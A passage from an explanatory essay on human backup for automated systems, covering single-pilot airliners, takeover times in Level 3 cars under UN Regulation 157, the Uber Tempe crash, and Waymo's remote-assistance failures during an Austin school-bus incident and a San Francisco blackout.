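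A second pilot notices when the first falls ill, which took about 90 seconds on average in one simulation. Rutten and colleagues judged that current sensors could not detect incapacitation as reliably, especially when it was only partial. A pilot flying alone also could not go to the toilet, which healthy pilots do about every two hours.

The study concluded that nobody can currently show that flying this way would be as safe as flying with two pilots. It did not show that it would be more dangerous. The researchers could not judge whether the systems meant to help the solo pilot would be good enough, because the manufacturers had not given them the details. EASA accepted the conclusion and said that new cockpit technology must first prove its benefit on flights with two pilots.

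In January 2025 EASA moved its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). The 2026 edition of EASA's safety plan puts the task on hold without giving a reason. The task's new title mentions "smart cockpits" and no longer mentions smaller crews.

The pilots' international federation, IFALPA, argues that automation can give two pilots extra protection but cannot make up for the loss of one. IFALPA has an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, as manufacturers do in selling aircraft. The removal of flight engineers shows that automation can sometimes replace a crew member safely, but it still left two people who could fly the aircraft and check each other, whereas single-pilot operation would leave only one.

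In 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withdrew exemptions that had let a single pilot fly certain Cessna Citations, which are small business jets. It cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the exemptions' conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). A month later, the head of the FAA supported looking for another way to allow single-pilot flights (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*).

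### Keeping pilots in practice

Regulators rely mostly on simulator training to maintain pilots' manual flying skills. Airline pilots in America and Europe must also have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, which they can do in a simulator. Since 2019, American airlines have had to train pilots to recover from full stalls and other loss of control, and to fly by hand with unreliable airspeed. These exercises closely match what went wrong on Air France 447.

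The FAA estimated in 2013 that the package of training rules containing these exercises would cost the industry roughly $270 million to $350 million and bring benefits of almost $690 million. The benefit estimate relies on a forecast of how many accidents the training would prevent, and serious accidents are now so rare that checking that forecast would take many years.

The FAA encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable, but it sets no minimum like the weekly manual period that Washington's metro introduced in 1988. In 2016 the US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA was not in a good position to know how often airline pilots flew by hand. Pilots get most of their hand-flying practice shortly after take-off and before landing. They rarely get any at cruising altitude, because the rules that let aircraft fly only 1,000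 feet above one another require altitude to be held automatically.

Practising manual flying with passengers on board carries some risk because a pilot will sometimes do worse than the autopilot, but too little practice is also risky. In July 2013 an Asiana Boeing 777 had to make a visual approach to San Francisco because the glide path signal was out of service. The crew let the aircraft get too low and too slow, partly because they misunderstood what the automatic throttle was doing. It hit a seawall, and three passengers died. The NTSB recommended that the airline, which favoured using as much automation as possible, give its pilots more manual flying.

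Simulator training prepares pilots better for emergencies they expect than for ones they don't. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) presented 18 airline pilots with emergencies such as stalls and engine failures. The pilots responded smoothly when the emergencies were presented as they had been in training, but their responses varied widely when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. An airline that rehearses the same stall at the same point in every session may be measuring how well its pilots remember the session. Varying the timing and adding misleading alerts would cost little, because the airline is already paying for the simulator.

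### People in command

David Mindell, a historian of engineering at MIT and a qualified pilot, thinks the idea of progress towards full automation is mistaken. CIO's *Cars should never be fully driverless, MIT prof says* summarises his historical case. Engineers first planned the Apollo moon landings as fully automatic, with the astronauts as passengers, but astronauts had an important part in all six landings, and the computer gave them better control. On a scale of automation from one to ten, Mindell puts Apollo near a "perfect 5". In airliners, he says, pilots constantly make small corrections and catch mistakes, including those of air traffic controllers.

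The right amount of automation depends on the task, and some tasks call for nearly full automation. Unattended metros run every day with no staff on board, and below the alert height an airliner can finish an automatic landing in fog even after part of the system fails. Both do narrow tasks in carefully controlled surroundings, so they don't refute Mindell's view of open-ended work like managing a whole flight.

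Mindell's argument is also about busy pilots, who know the state of the flight when something fails because they have been planning the route, talking to controllers, watching the weather and deciding when to use the autopilot. After two hours of watching a steady display, a pilot is much closer to Bainbridge's operator. On a long flight the same two pilots do both kinds of work, and the proposal to leave one of them alone during cruise would remove the other when there is the least to do.

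## Cars that hand control back to the driver

Most car drivers have never trained to take over from automation. They have no copilot to notice a mistake, and the next vehicle may be only two seconds ahead. Their one advantage over a pilot is that a car can stop. Engineers disagree about how much the driver should have to do before the car stops itself.

SAE International, an American engineering body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and correct any mistake, even without a warning. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the car issues a request. A Level 4 car that cannot continue brings itself to a safe state without help from anyone inside. The levels describe how the driver and the car divide the work, so a higher level does not always mean a more capable car. Some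 Level 2 systems can drive through a city under supervision, while the first Level 3 systems worked only in slow motorway traffic.

### From the alert to steady steering

Suppose a Level 3 car is approaching roadworks where the lane markings end, and its driver is reading on a phone. When an alarm sounds, the driver looks up within a second or so, but then has to put the phone down, find the wheel and pedals, work out what is happening on the road and choose between braking and steering. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies of this process and found that drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds after the alert or hazard to begin braking, steering or pressing a button to take control.

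Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the driver's first conscious input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, defines it this way. The input is typically a turn of the steering wheel by more than two degrees or a press of the brake pedal by more than 10%, and a driver can do either before knowing what is in the next lane.

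Steering takes much longer to settle. In a simulator study published in 2014, Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after the automation switched off to steady their position in the lane. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 1.3 to 1.4 km in that time. After about the first ten seconds, drivers steered more steadily if the automation had switched off at a predictable time than if it had switched off because they were looking away. Even within the lane, unsteady steering leaves less room for error while the driver is still taking in the traffic.

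### How long drivers take

The 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected had a mean of 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. They also compared conditions within the same studies, which better shows what makes drivers slower or faster.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed, rather than alert with nothing else to do | 1.19 seconds slower |
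| Other traffic on the road, rather than none | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Watching or reading something hands-free, rather than doing nothing else | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Alert with sound, rather than a visual alert alone | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Taking over for the second time, rather than the first | 1.00 second faster |
| A longer time limit, rather than a shorter one | 1.35 seconds slower |

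The effect of the time limit suggests that some slow drivers saw no need to hurry. The longest average takeover time, nearly 20 seconds, came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown. Drivers also improved on their second attempt, which is more worrying for carmakers because an owner may go months between difficult takeovers, while a volunteer in a simulator may face several in an afternoon.

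Drivers at Level 2, who were supposed to be watching the road, took over in 2.14 seconds on average, compared with 2.80 seconds at Level 3 and above. Watching the road therefore seems to save only about two-thirds of a second, although the experiments differed in other ways. A driver who has been watching should also have a better idea of what to do next, which takeover time does not measure. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a 2020 presentation, Martens and Zhang pointed out that the meta-analysis covered the speed of takeovers but not their quality, and that the drivers who crash are likely to be far from the average.

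Almost all of this evidence comes from simulators, and only five of the 129 studies used real cars. Liang and colleagues cite reports from four manufacturers testing automated cars on real roads, in which the average takeover time was 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers. But these were test drivers whose job was to watch for trouble, so their times are weak evidence of how quickly an owner absorbed in a film would respond.

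A small share of drivers take much longer than average to take back control. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, older drivers who were reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve that often fits response times, about one takeover in 80 would take more than ten seconds. At that rate, a driver who received one request a week would exceed ten seconds about once every year and a half.

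Liang and colleagues say that takeovers go better as the time limit rises above what the driver needs, but worse if it becomes unnecessarily long. A very early request can look like a false alarm, so some drivers may ignore it. The researchers suggest that the car should predict how long its driver will need and add a margin. The idea is promising but largely untested, and a car that underestimated its driver's drowsiness would give too little time to someone who needed extra.

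These experiments also provide little evidence about how skills decay over years of automated driving. In a briefing for the British road safety body PACTS, Reed separates the "acute" effects of using automation from the "chronic" ones. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) write in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* that experimental evidence for the chronic effects is scarce, partly because a proper test would need some people to give up automation for a long period. They cite a 1958 laboratory study in which people practised keeping a model plane level, returned one to two years later, and performed worse for about the first 15 minutes. At that rate, a driver would recover the skill during a short trip, but not in time for an emergency takeover.

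### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 sets the international rules for automated lane-keeping systems, the main kind of Level 3 system. It originally limited them to 60 km/h. An amendment adopted in June 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022).

When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. Any entertainment on the car's own screens shuts off immediately. If the driver does not respond, the car begins to stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. It switches on its hazard lights and slows at no more than about 4 metres per second squared, which is firm braking but much gentler than an emergency stop. The table shows how far the car would travel if it held its speed for the full ten seconds.

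| | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in 2.72 seconds, the average takeover time | 45 m | 98 m |
| Distance in ten seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| Distance to stop afterwards, at 4 m/s² | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total if the driver never responds | about 200 m | about 525 m |

Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time, and the automatic stop covers drivers who take longer. But ten seconds is much less than the 35 to 40 seconds the Leeds drivers needed to steady their steering.

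For a planned event, such as the end of the approved road, the regulation requires the demand to come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it, even if nobody responds. Unexpected events do not always allow this much warning. If a car travelling at 130 km/h first detected a stationary lorry 250 metres ahead, it would reach the lorry in less than seven seconds at that speed. The regulation therefore requires the car to deal with an imminent collision itself. Hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, would stop the car in this example in about 82 metres. The car must also keep a minimum distance from the vehicle in front. According to the legal text reproduced by Lexploria, a legal research site, this distance is the car's speed multiplied by a set time gap.

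So in the most urgent cases the driver is hardly a backup, like a pilot below the alert height in an automatic landing. If the car detects the lorry, it has to brake without waiting for the driver. If it doesn't, it issues no alert, and a driver watching a film won't see the lorry either. A Level 3 driver can usually correct only the failures that the automation detects, and mostly helps the journey continue.

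An automatic stop is also riskier for a car than for a metro train, because a car stopped in a motorway lane depends on other drivers noticing it. The risk is lower in a traffic jam, where everyone is moving slowly, which is one reason to start with low-speed systems.

### Why Google gave up on handover

Google tried having people supervise its cars before it decided to build cars that needed no driver. In 2012 it lent automated cars to employees from outside the project for the motorway part of their commute. They promised to pay full attention and knew that a camera was recording them. Google reported in October 2015 that they had quickly come to trust the cars and stopped watching as they should. One employee turned round to search the back seat for a laptop while the car was going 65 mph.

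John Krafcik, who ran the project after it became the company Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that recordings had also shown people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones. He called the findings "pretty scary" and said people found it hard to take over because they had lost track of their surroundings. Google considered ways to keep drivers engaged, but chose to develop cars that could complete a journey without human intervention.

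Google had an interest in making these statements, because it was competing with carmakers that planned to add automation gradually and it gained from the idea that their approach was dangerous. It did not say how often employees stopped paying attention, so nobody can tell whether the incidents were typical. Google had also told the employees to watch the road, as drivers must at Level 2. Their behaviour is good evidence against relying on people to supervise a car that nearly always drives well, but it does not show what would happen at Level 3, where drivers may look away and the car has to warn them to take over.

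### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Uber's test cars in Arizona relied on human supervision too. One hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe at about 10 p.m. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes failures in the automation, in the human supervision and in how Uber combined the two.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier movements when predicting her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside marked crossings. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but waited another second, because Uber had added a delay to stop false alarms from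 causing sudden braking. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

According to the NTSB findings quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News, the safety driver had been looking down for an extended period towards a phone at the bottom of the centre console. The car was travelling at roughly 20 metres a second, and braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, would have stopped it in about 29 metres. Starting to brake a second and a half before the impact could therefore have prevented it. A driver who was watching the road might well have done so, though Herzberg would have been harder to see at night.

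The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever the computer was driving, to stop the two systems interfering with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements and found that its braking system would have avoided the collision in 17. Uber had reduced unneeded emergency stops by making the car depend more on the person in the driving seat.

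Uber had also made the safety driver's job harder. Less than five months before the crash, it cut the safety drivers in each car from two to one, while its rival Cruise used two (Fortune, 2019). The remaining driver also had to monitor messages on a screen and mark events for engineers to review. A second person handling the screen would have left the driver free to watch the road, though Norman's warning about people who rely on one another suggests that adding a person does not guarantee better supervision.

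The NTSB gave the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber's weak assessment of risk, its poor oversight of drivers and its lack of measures against automation complacency. Uber could have checked recordings from inside the cars but rarely did. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had already decided not to charge the company. After the crash, Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. If the company's claim was right, fixing the automation would have helped more than finding a better driver to supervise it.

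### Choosing what to ask of the driver

One option is to skip Level 3, as Google did. In *Nature article on driverless cars*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2018) described, without endorsing, the argument that keeping people in charge brings well-known, unsolved problems and may be worse than full automation. If there is no driver to rely on, engineers also have to find a safe response to every failure they can foresee. Uber, for example, relied on a person for emergency braking, which it could not have done in a car without a driver.

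One argument for keeping the driver as a fallback is that cars that don't need one may take many years to arrive on most roads. Until then, people will drive manually, with the crashes that involves, or use Level 2 systems that they have to supervise. A Level 3 car that works well in motorway jams could prevent some of those crashes now. Driverless taxis also still rely on some human help, from remote staff who respond to the cars' requests for guidance.

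Another option is to keep the driver engaged. De Winter and colleagues describe haptic shared control, in which a motor gently turns the steering wheel towards the path the computer has chosen. The driver keeps hold of the wheel, feels what the automation is doing and can overpower it. Because the driver never stops driving, there is no sudden takeover. Supporters mainly expect this to help people catch the automation's errors, rather than to drive better than a person alone.

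De Winter and colleagues disagreed about whether shared control is worthwhile. One of them doubts that it improves much on manual driving, and prefers to let the car do the whole task where it can and brake automatically in an emergency. Buyers also mostly hope to get time back, and shared control doesn't give them any. The group eventually agreed that shared control works better in moderately complicated surroundings, and that handing the whole task to the car works better in simple ones. On that view, a car could let the driver look away in a motorway jam but would do better to share the steering on a city street.

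Only telling the driver to watch is a much weaker form of engagement. In 2024 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed an investigation into Tesla's Level 2 Autopilot. It found that in 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. These figures exclude successful takeovers, so they do not give a failure rate, but they do show that having enough time does little to help a driver who is not watching.

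The remaining option is to allow handover but require a long warning and an automatic stop, as Regulation 157 does. Most drivers in experiments respond within ten seconds, and when a driver does not, the car should usually stop without a collision. The rule also sets a more realistic standard of responsibility. Calvert, Johnsen and George cite takeover times of two to 26 seconds in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (2024), and warn that the law can hold drivers responsible when they cannot realistically regain control in time.

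Critics can answer that ten seconds is too short for drivers to steady their steering. The car could partly solve this by continuing to help with steering and emergency braking for a minute after the takeover. Critics can also object that stopping in a fast lane is dangerous, and the car could reduce that danger by pulling onto the hard shoulder where there is one. Their third objection is that a driver who is looking away will miss anything the car misses, which can only be solved by making undetected failures very rare. A Level 3 car that did all this would be close to a Level 4 car on the roads where it worked. That seems the safest form of Level 3, but it is also the most expensive to build.

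### Level 3 in late 2026

Cost has been a large part of the problem for carmakers. Mercedes received German approval for its Drive Pilot at the end of 2021 and launched it in Nevada and California in 2023. 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026) reported that the option cost between €5,000 and €9,000 in Germany, and $2,500 a year in the United States. At first, Drive Pilot worked only in heavy traffic on mapped motorways, in daylight and good weather, at speeds up to about 40 mph. Germany later allowed speeds up to 95 km/h (about 59 mph), but the new S-Class, launched in January 2026, came without the system.

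BMW also left Level 3 out of its updated 7 Series. Its head of development said in March 2026 that there was not enough demand to make Level 3 profitable (S&P Global, 2026). Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, reported in November that development was continuing. Stellantis shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025. Audi gave up on Level 3 years ago and now offers hands-free Level 2 driving on its largest SUV (Carscoops, *Audi Gives Its Biggest SUV Level 2 Hands-Free Driving*, 2026).

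The law has also limited sales. S&P Global named Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany among the few countries that had written the 130 km/h rules into national law, and American carmakers have to deal with individual states. Manufacturers are also liable for crashes while a Level 3 system is driving, whereas at Level 2 the driver remains responsible. But in December 2025, China's industry ministry approved two models, from Changan and BAIC, for Level 3 driving on specified roads.

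None of the companies withdrew Level 3 because drivers had failed to take over in time, so the withdrawals are not evidence that handover is unsafe. They could even make driving less safe. According to DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*, Mercedes is replacing Drive Pilot with supervised Level 2 systems, including one that will let American drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 85 mph from spring 2027. A Drive Pilot user could expect about ten seconds' warning and an automatic stop. A Level 2 driver has to notice the car's mistakes without any guaranteed warning, at twice the speed. Cameras that check whether drivers are watching the road will help, but they can't detect whether a driver is thinking about it.

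Mercedes's longer-term plans have changed too. Earlier in the year the company told WardsAuto that it was working on a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph, which would need duplicate steering, braking and power. By November its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said it would go straight to Level 4, with production after 2030. *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'* (St. John and Householder, 2026) reported that General Motors still plans to sell an "eyes-off" system in 2028, starting with an electric Cadillac, and that several competitors are aiming for the same year. GM has been measuring volunteers' eye movements, sweating and signs of stress in a simulator. Those tests should help it design better alerts, but they cannot show how owners will respond after a year in which the car has hardly ever needed them to take over.

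There appears to be no published crash rate for Level 3 driving, and a useful one would take years to collect. On American roads, a little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that Level 3 was no worse, carmakers would need about 250 million Level 3 miles without a death. If 10,000 cars each covered 2,000 miles a year in Level 3 mode, that would take more than 12 years, and longer for a system used only in traffic jams, where deaths are rarer. Carmakers could publish more useful figures much sooner. Regulation 157 already requires cars to record each transition demand and each automatic stop, so carmakers could report how often drivers fail to respond and how often another vehicle then hits the stopped car.

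## Robotaxis that ask remote staff for help

After Google gave up on handing control back to a driver, its project became Waymo, whose taxis now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Their human fallback is a remote agent, who may be in another state or on another continent. In uncertain situations, the software can send the agent a question. About 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). With one agent for every 43 cars, the cars have to do almost all of the driving themselves.

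### Advice and remote driving

Several companies described their remote staff in letters to Edward Markey, a US senator who was investigating them. According to Waymo's letter, a car sends a request when it meets something ambiguous. Software passes the request to an agent trained for that type of question, who answers it or suggests a path around an obstacle. The car can accept the advice, delay acting on it or reject it. In one example, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. After each request, the agent returns to a pool and takes the next one, which may come from a different car.

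Remote agents answer in seconds on average, and Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent replies. Agents at Zoox, another robotaxi company, can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and see what the car plans to do.

The car's ability to reject advice is more useful when remote staff suggest a path than when they explain what something means. The car can check a suggested path against its sensor data and reject it if it would hit a cyclist. But it has little basis for rejecting an explanation, because it requested help when its own interpretation was uncertain.

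In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers, brakes and accelerates over a radio link. Tesla allows this as a last resort, and staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less. They can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 had never used it outside training. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, does not allow remote control. Delay matters much more in remote driving. During a 300-millisecond signal delay, a vehicle travels about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and more than 5 metres at 40 mph.

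Remote agents are too slow to prevent most collisions, but they can help afterwards. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old girl who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the NTSB, an agent in Michigan then called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The girl reported minor injuries.

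Remote assistance avoids some of the problems Bainbridge described. Agents do not have to watch a machine that hardly ever needs them, and they answer questions throughout a shift, so their skills have little time to fade. However, they usually know nothing about what happened in the minute before a question arrived. Waymo also measures their speed and accuracy, and timing them may encourage some to hurry.

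### Austin, 12 January 2026

At about 7.55 am, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) draws on video of what happened next.

An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and while it waited, another car overtook it and passed the bus. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, as did the car behind it, but there was no crash.

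The Waymo car seems to have been handling the school bus correctly until the agent's answer led it to set off too early. But it might have made the same mistake without the agent. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled its software because cars that stopped for school buses sometimes started again while the lights and stop arms were still active, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Five other vehicles also passed the bus that morning, four of them while the Waymo car was stopped.

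Waymo's trouble with school buses had begun months earlier. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, cited 19 illegal passings that the school district had documented by late November. Waymo blamed a software issue. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo updated the cars on 17 November and said they now did better around school buses than human drivers.

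Waymo vehicles continued to pass school buses illegally, and the NTSB added a 25 March 2026 incident in Austin to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). In November, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the update (Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

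It is not clear how many of these cases involved an agent. Markey asked the companies for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part, but Waymo declined to provide details, calling them confidential. The Austin case shows that an agent can give a harmful answer and the car may follow it, but not how often that happens.

It is also unclear whether Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers around school buses. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, roughly estimated in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that they break the rules perhaps ten times as often. Another rough calculation suggests the opposite. A survey cited in School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* put illegal passings of stopped school buses in the United States at about 39.3 million a year. Americans drive roughly 3.2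 trillion miles a year, or about 80,000 miles per illegal passing. At that rate, Waymo's fleet, which covers 4 million miles a week, would pass about 50 stopped buses a week.

The documented cases are far fewer than that, but cameras and bystanders probably miss many, and Waymo drives some of its miles at night, when there are no school buses to pass. A fair comparison would require knowing how many stopped school buses each kind of driver encounters.

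Waymo could have reduced the risk without waiting for that comparison. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the school district had asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it fixed the problem, but Waymo refused. A commenter on Koopman's article argued that cars that are much safer overall may be worth having even if they do worse in a few rare situations. That is a good argument against banning the cars, but pausing service near schools for a few hours a day would have kept most of the benefit.

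### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but sometimes a car asked a remote agent to confirm that it should go and waited for the answer.

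Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities commission a timeline of the power cuts. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable problems. At about 3 pm, Waymo began returning some cars to its depots because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation from remote staff rose far above their usual level. Answers took longer, and some cars waited at junctions. At about 5.55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park or recall the cars.

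Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of needing outside help to proceed. Many cars must have stopped more than once, so reports of more than 1,500 stalled cars overstated the number. The count also includes cars held up by ordinary traffic. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car after the rest.

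The stops still seriously harmed the emergency response. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. Emergency services also had trouble reaching Waymo's staff. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on the company's hotline for first responders.

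### When every car asks at once

An invented example shows how a fallback can work well on ordinary days and then fail within minutes. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars on the road, and an agent needs 30 seconds to answer a question. Each car waits until it gets an answer. A car drives for an average of an hour between questions on an ordinary day, but only ten minutes in a blackout.

| | Ordinary day | Blackout | Blackout with twice the staff |
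|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Questions per minute if no car is waiting | 13 | 80 | 80 |
| Questions the agents can answer per minute | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Cars standing still once the queue settles | about 7 | about 600 | about 400 |
| Average time from question to answer | about 32 seconds | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |

On the ordinary day, the cars ask for help for unrelated reasons, so their questions are spread out and ten agents are enough. By chance, 80 questions would practically never arrive in the same minute. In the blackout, one cause prompts all the cars to ask, and about 380 of them would be standing still after ten minutes. A waiting car sends no new questions, so the queue stops growing when only 200 cars are still moving. Those cars send 20 questions a minute, which is as many as the agents can answer.

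Doubling the staff would still leave half the fleet stopped. The company would need about 40 agents to keep up, and most of them would have nothing to do on ordinary days.

The real situation may have been worse than this simple queue in some ways. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggested that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make the delays compound. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking one another, so a car might have stayed stuck even after an agent answered its request.

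Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage affected mobile networks as well as traffic lights. A Waymo spokesperson said the outage's effect on local connectivity had delayed some confirmations, according to Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*. The outage both created the need for help and made help harder to get, which is the common-mode error that Norman warned about.

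### Waymo's fix and its critics

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests its cars send to staff. Staff can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars there more information and reduces their requests about dark signals. An alert also warns staff when such requests suddenly increase. This is a sensible place to start because, in the invented example, returning to one request an hour would clear the queue without extra agents. But marking blackouts will not help if the next surge has a different cause, such as a flood or an earthquake that leaves rubble in the streets.

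Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He said the company should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble started. Waymo took almost an hour to do so after the requests surged, which supports his criticism. In the invented example, more than 500 cars would be standing still after 20 minutes. But suspending the service would not have cleared the streets immediately, because cars heading for a depot still had to cross dark junctions.

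The design of the cars also contributed. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment and kept them as the fleet grew. Some of the checks were probably unnecessary, since Waymo's cars may ask for help even when they can confidently proceed. An unneeded request, like an unneeded takeover, does little harm on a quiet street, but during the blackout it could leave a car blocking a junction and lengthen the wait for every other car that had asked for help.

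A car waiting in a junction is not in a safe state. Waymo told Markey that a car which loses contact with its agents can drive on and find a place to pull over, but in San Francisco many cars were apparently still connected and queuing for an agent. According to Smith, a car that pauses in a traffic lane for help, where a human driver would not, should arguably count as Level 3 rather than Level 4. Aurora requires its lorries to stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. Robotaxis could similarly stop waiting for help after a set time and either park or cross the junction when their turn comes.

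A 2024 California law gave robotaxi companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. That should help a dispatcher who needs a car moved, but it would not get the car a faster answer from a remote agent. A company could meet the rule while hundreds of its cars were waiting for an agent.

### What the companies would not disclose

None of the seven companies in Senator Edward J. Markey's inquiry would say how often their remote staff help the cars, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which his office published in March 2026. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and said the raw number of requests would reveal little because its cars resolve most of them without help. It has a point about the raw number, but companies could instead report how often an answer changes what a car does, how often the answer is wrong, and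 how long the slowest answers take. Those figures would help outsiders judge whether remote staff prevent more harm than they cause.

The inquiry also found that Waymo was the only company using remote staff overseas. About half its agents are in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence rather than an American one. The typical one-way delay is 250 milliseconds for agents abroad and 150 milliseconds for those in the United States. Markey's office saw both the licences and the delay as safety risks and asked whether either had contributed to the mistake in Austin. Neither seems likely to have done so, because the agent was in Michigan and a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly matter with a stationary bus.

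Its finding about bad advice is more convincing. Every company had claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous instructions from remote staff, but the car in Austin acted on a wrong answer and drove past a bus that was loading children. The inquiry found no federal standards for remote assistance. Markey urged NHTSA to investigate further and said he was working on legislation.

### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

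Waymo's crash record is strong evidence for its overall approach. The company told Markey that in its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. It gave a figure of 88% for San Francisco alone. Differences in roads, hours and the age of the cars could explain part of the gap, but they would have to be very large to explain all of it.

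The comparison is with all human drivers, including drunk and tired ones, so the advantage over a sober, alert driver in a new car would probably be smaller. It also cannot show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths, because at the national average rate human drivers would be involved in only about 1.5 deaths over that distance. Even a record with no deaths could be partly luck.

Remote agents were available throughout those miles, so the record reflects how the cars and the agents performed together. It is good evidence that a taxi doesn't need a person ready to take the wheel, but it cannot show how the cars would perform without remote help. The crash figures also leave out most of the harm described here, since a car can illegally pass a school bus or hold up an ambulance for 40 minutes without hitting anything.

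## Ukraine's power grid: restoring supply by hand

In December 2015, attackers took over the computers that controlled the grid at three Ukrainian power companies and caused a blackout. The control room operators, who were on duty as live backups, could do almost nothing. The companies ended the blackout by sending crews out in trucks to switch the power back on by hand.

### 23 December 2015

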